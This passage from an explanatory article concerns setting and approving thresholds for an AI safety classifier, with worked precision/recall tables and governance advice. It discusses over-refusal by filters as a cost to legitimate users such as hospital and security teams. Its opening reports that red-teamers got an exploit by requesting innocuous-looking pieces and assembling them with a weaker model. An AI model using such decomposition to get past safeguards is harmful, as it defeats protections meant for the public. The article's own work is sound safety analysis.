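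Anthropic also tested the new filter with human and automated attackers. An automated attacker, allowed 400 attempts per task, found Fable 5.1 about as hard to break as Fable 5. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on it and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they got one with help from a weaker model, after asking Fable for pieces that each looked defensive or educational. No threshold applied to single exchanges would stop that approach without also blocking a lot of legitimate work.

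Another test in the system card used real traffic, but Anthropic used its monitoring probes to select the exchanges, so the test left out any request the probes did not flag. None of these tests estimates how many harmful requests got through on an ordinary day, which would require a random sample of allowed traffic.

### The case for loosening

Complaints are biased evidence, but they can still be right. In the worked example, the range from 0.80 to 0.90 contains five harmless exchanges for every harmful one. If a miss is less than five times as bad as a false positive, the provider should raise its threshold to 0.90.

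Some false positives can do serious harm. A filter might block a hospital security team using the model to trace an intruder while the hospital's systems are down, or a patient trying to understand a test result at night, when no doctor is available. In biology, useful and dangerous work often involve the same materials. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. In its August post, the company acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

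Overblocking can also weaken security. Attackers blocked by one model can switch to another, or download one with no filter, while defenders at a large company may have to use the tools their employer has approved. Most security specialists think that finding and disclosing vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers, and Anthropic cites the US government's agreement as a reason not to block all such work.

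False positives can also go unreported. If users complain about one in every 20, another 570 harmless exchanges a day are blocked without a complaint. Some of these users rephrase the question and get an answer, but others give up. A provider that dismissed complaints as noise would underestimate this harm, just as it underestimates misses.

A miss can also become less harmful over time as other tools gain the same abilities. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before then, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would rate zero on the company's severity scale, because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw. A provider may therefore have good reason to allow requests that it once blocked.

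### Better classifier, higher threshold or narrower policy

A provider can cut false positives from 600 to 100 a day in several ways that look alike from outside. In the third row below, a retrained classifier still catches the same 400 harmful exchanges. In the last row, the provider raises the threshold and rewrites its policy so that the 100 harmful exchanges scoring between 0.80 and 0.90 no longer count as harmful.

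| Change | Blocked | Precision | Recall | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 40% | 60% | 270 |
| Threshold raised to 0.90 | 400 | 75% | 45% | 370 |
| Better classifier | 500 | 80% | 60% | 270 |
| Threshold raised and policy narrowed | 400 | 75% | 53% | 270 |

The provider could truthfully announce 83% fewer false positives whether it raised the threshold or improved the classifier. Users would notice little difference, and precision would be almost the same, but only raising the threshold would let more harmful content through.

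Narrowing the policy can hide the extra misses caused by raising the threshold. The filter in the last row makes the same decisions as the one with only a higher threshold, but its official number of misses is back to 270. The new policy may be right, as it arguably was for finding vulnerabilities in source code. The provider can show the effect of the change by labeling the same exchanges under both the old and new policies and reporting the results separately.

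Many updates combine all three changes. A retrained classifier usually needs a new threshold, and new training data may reflect a new policy. The provider can separate the effects by first setting the new classifier's threshold so that it blocks the same number of harmless exchanges as the old one. If it then catches more harmful exchanges, it is the better classifier. The provider can then use the improvement to catch more harm or to block fewer innocent users.

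### Approving a change to the threshold

Anyone who proposes a change should have to report its effect on both kinds of error. To evaluate the move to 0.90, reviewers would read the 600 blocked exchanges that scored between the two thresholds, which would take only 20 hours at two minutes each. They would find about 500 harmless exchanges and 100 harmful ones, and could describe some of the harmful ones in detail to whoever makes the decision.

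A log of past changes would let people see the total effect of many small steps. An entry might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Change | Threshold from 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Reason | Complaints from security teams |
| Harmless blocks avoided | 100 a day |
| Harmful exchanges newly allowed | 20 a day |
| Harmful exchanges caught, compared with the previous setting | 300 instead of 320 (down 6%) |
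| Harmful exchanges caught, compared with the original setting | 300 instead of 400 (down 25%) |
| Approved by | Name, and who they report to |
| Review date | 30 days later, with the predicted and actual results |

The shuttle engineers' reviews lacked a comparison with the original setting. The log should also cover exemptions and deployers' settings, because they can reduce recall as much as a new threshold does. If staff loosen a filter temporarily, for a product launch or an important customer, the change should expire automatically unless someone renews it.

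A recall floor is the minimum recall that a provider sets before anyone proposes a change. If the floor in the worked example were 55%, moving the threshold to 0.90 would clearly violate it. But recall is hard to measure precisely. Even after a month of well-planned sampling, the provider would know only that its current recall was between about 53% and 69%, so it couldn't be sure that the current threshold met the floor.

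A second limit can avoid that problem by requiring any new setting to catch, say, 95% of the harmful exchanges that the original setting caught. Reviewers can check this from blocked exchanges alone. In the example, the limit would let the threshold rise no higher than 0.82, where the filter catches 380 of the original 400. The provider should set a separate limit for each type of harm. It still needs random samples of allowed traffic, because this limit doesn't account for new attacks that the original setting would also have missed.

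If the provider concludes that the limit itself is wrong, it can change the limit, but it should do so as a separate decision with its own reasons. Otherwise the limit will tend to move whenever a popular proposal fails to meet it.

Someone other than the product's owner should approve any loosening. The owner hears the complaints and is usually responsible for growth, so even a careful owner will see more reasons to loosen than to wait. An approver responsible only for misses would have the opposite bias and might never allow a threshold to rise. The best choice is probably someone whose pay and promotion depend on neither growth nor misses, who sees both the harmful exchanges and the complaints, and who has the authority to refuse.
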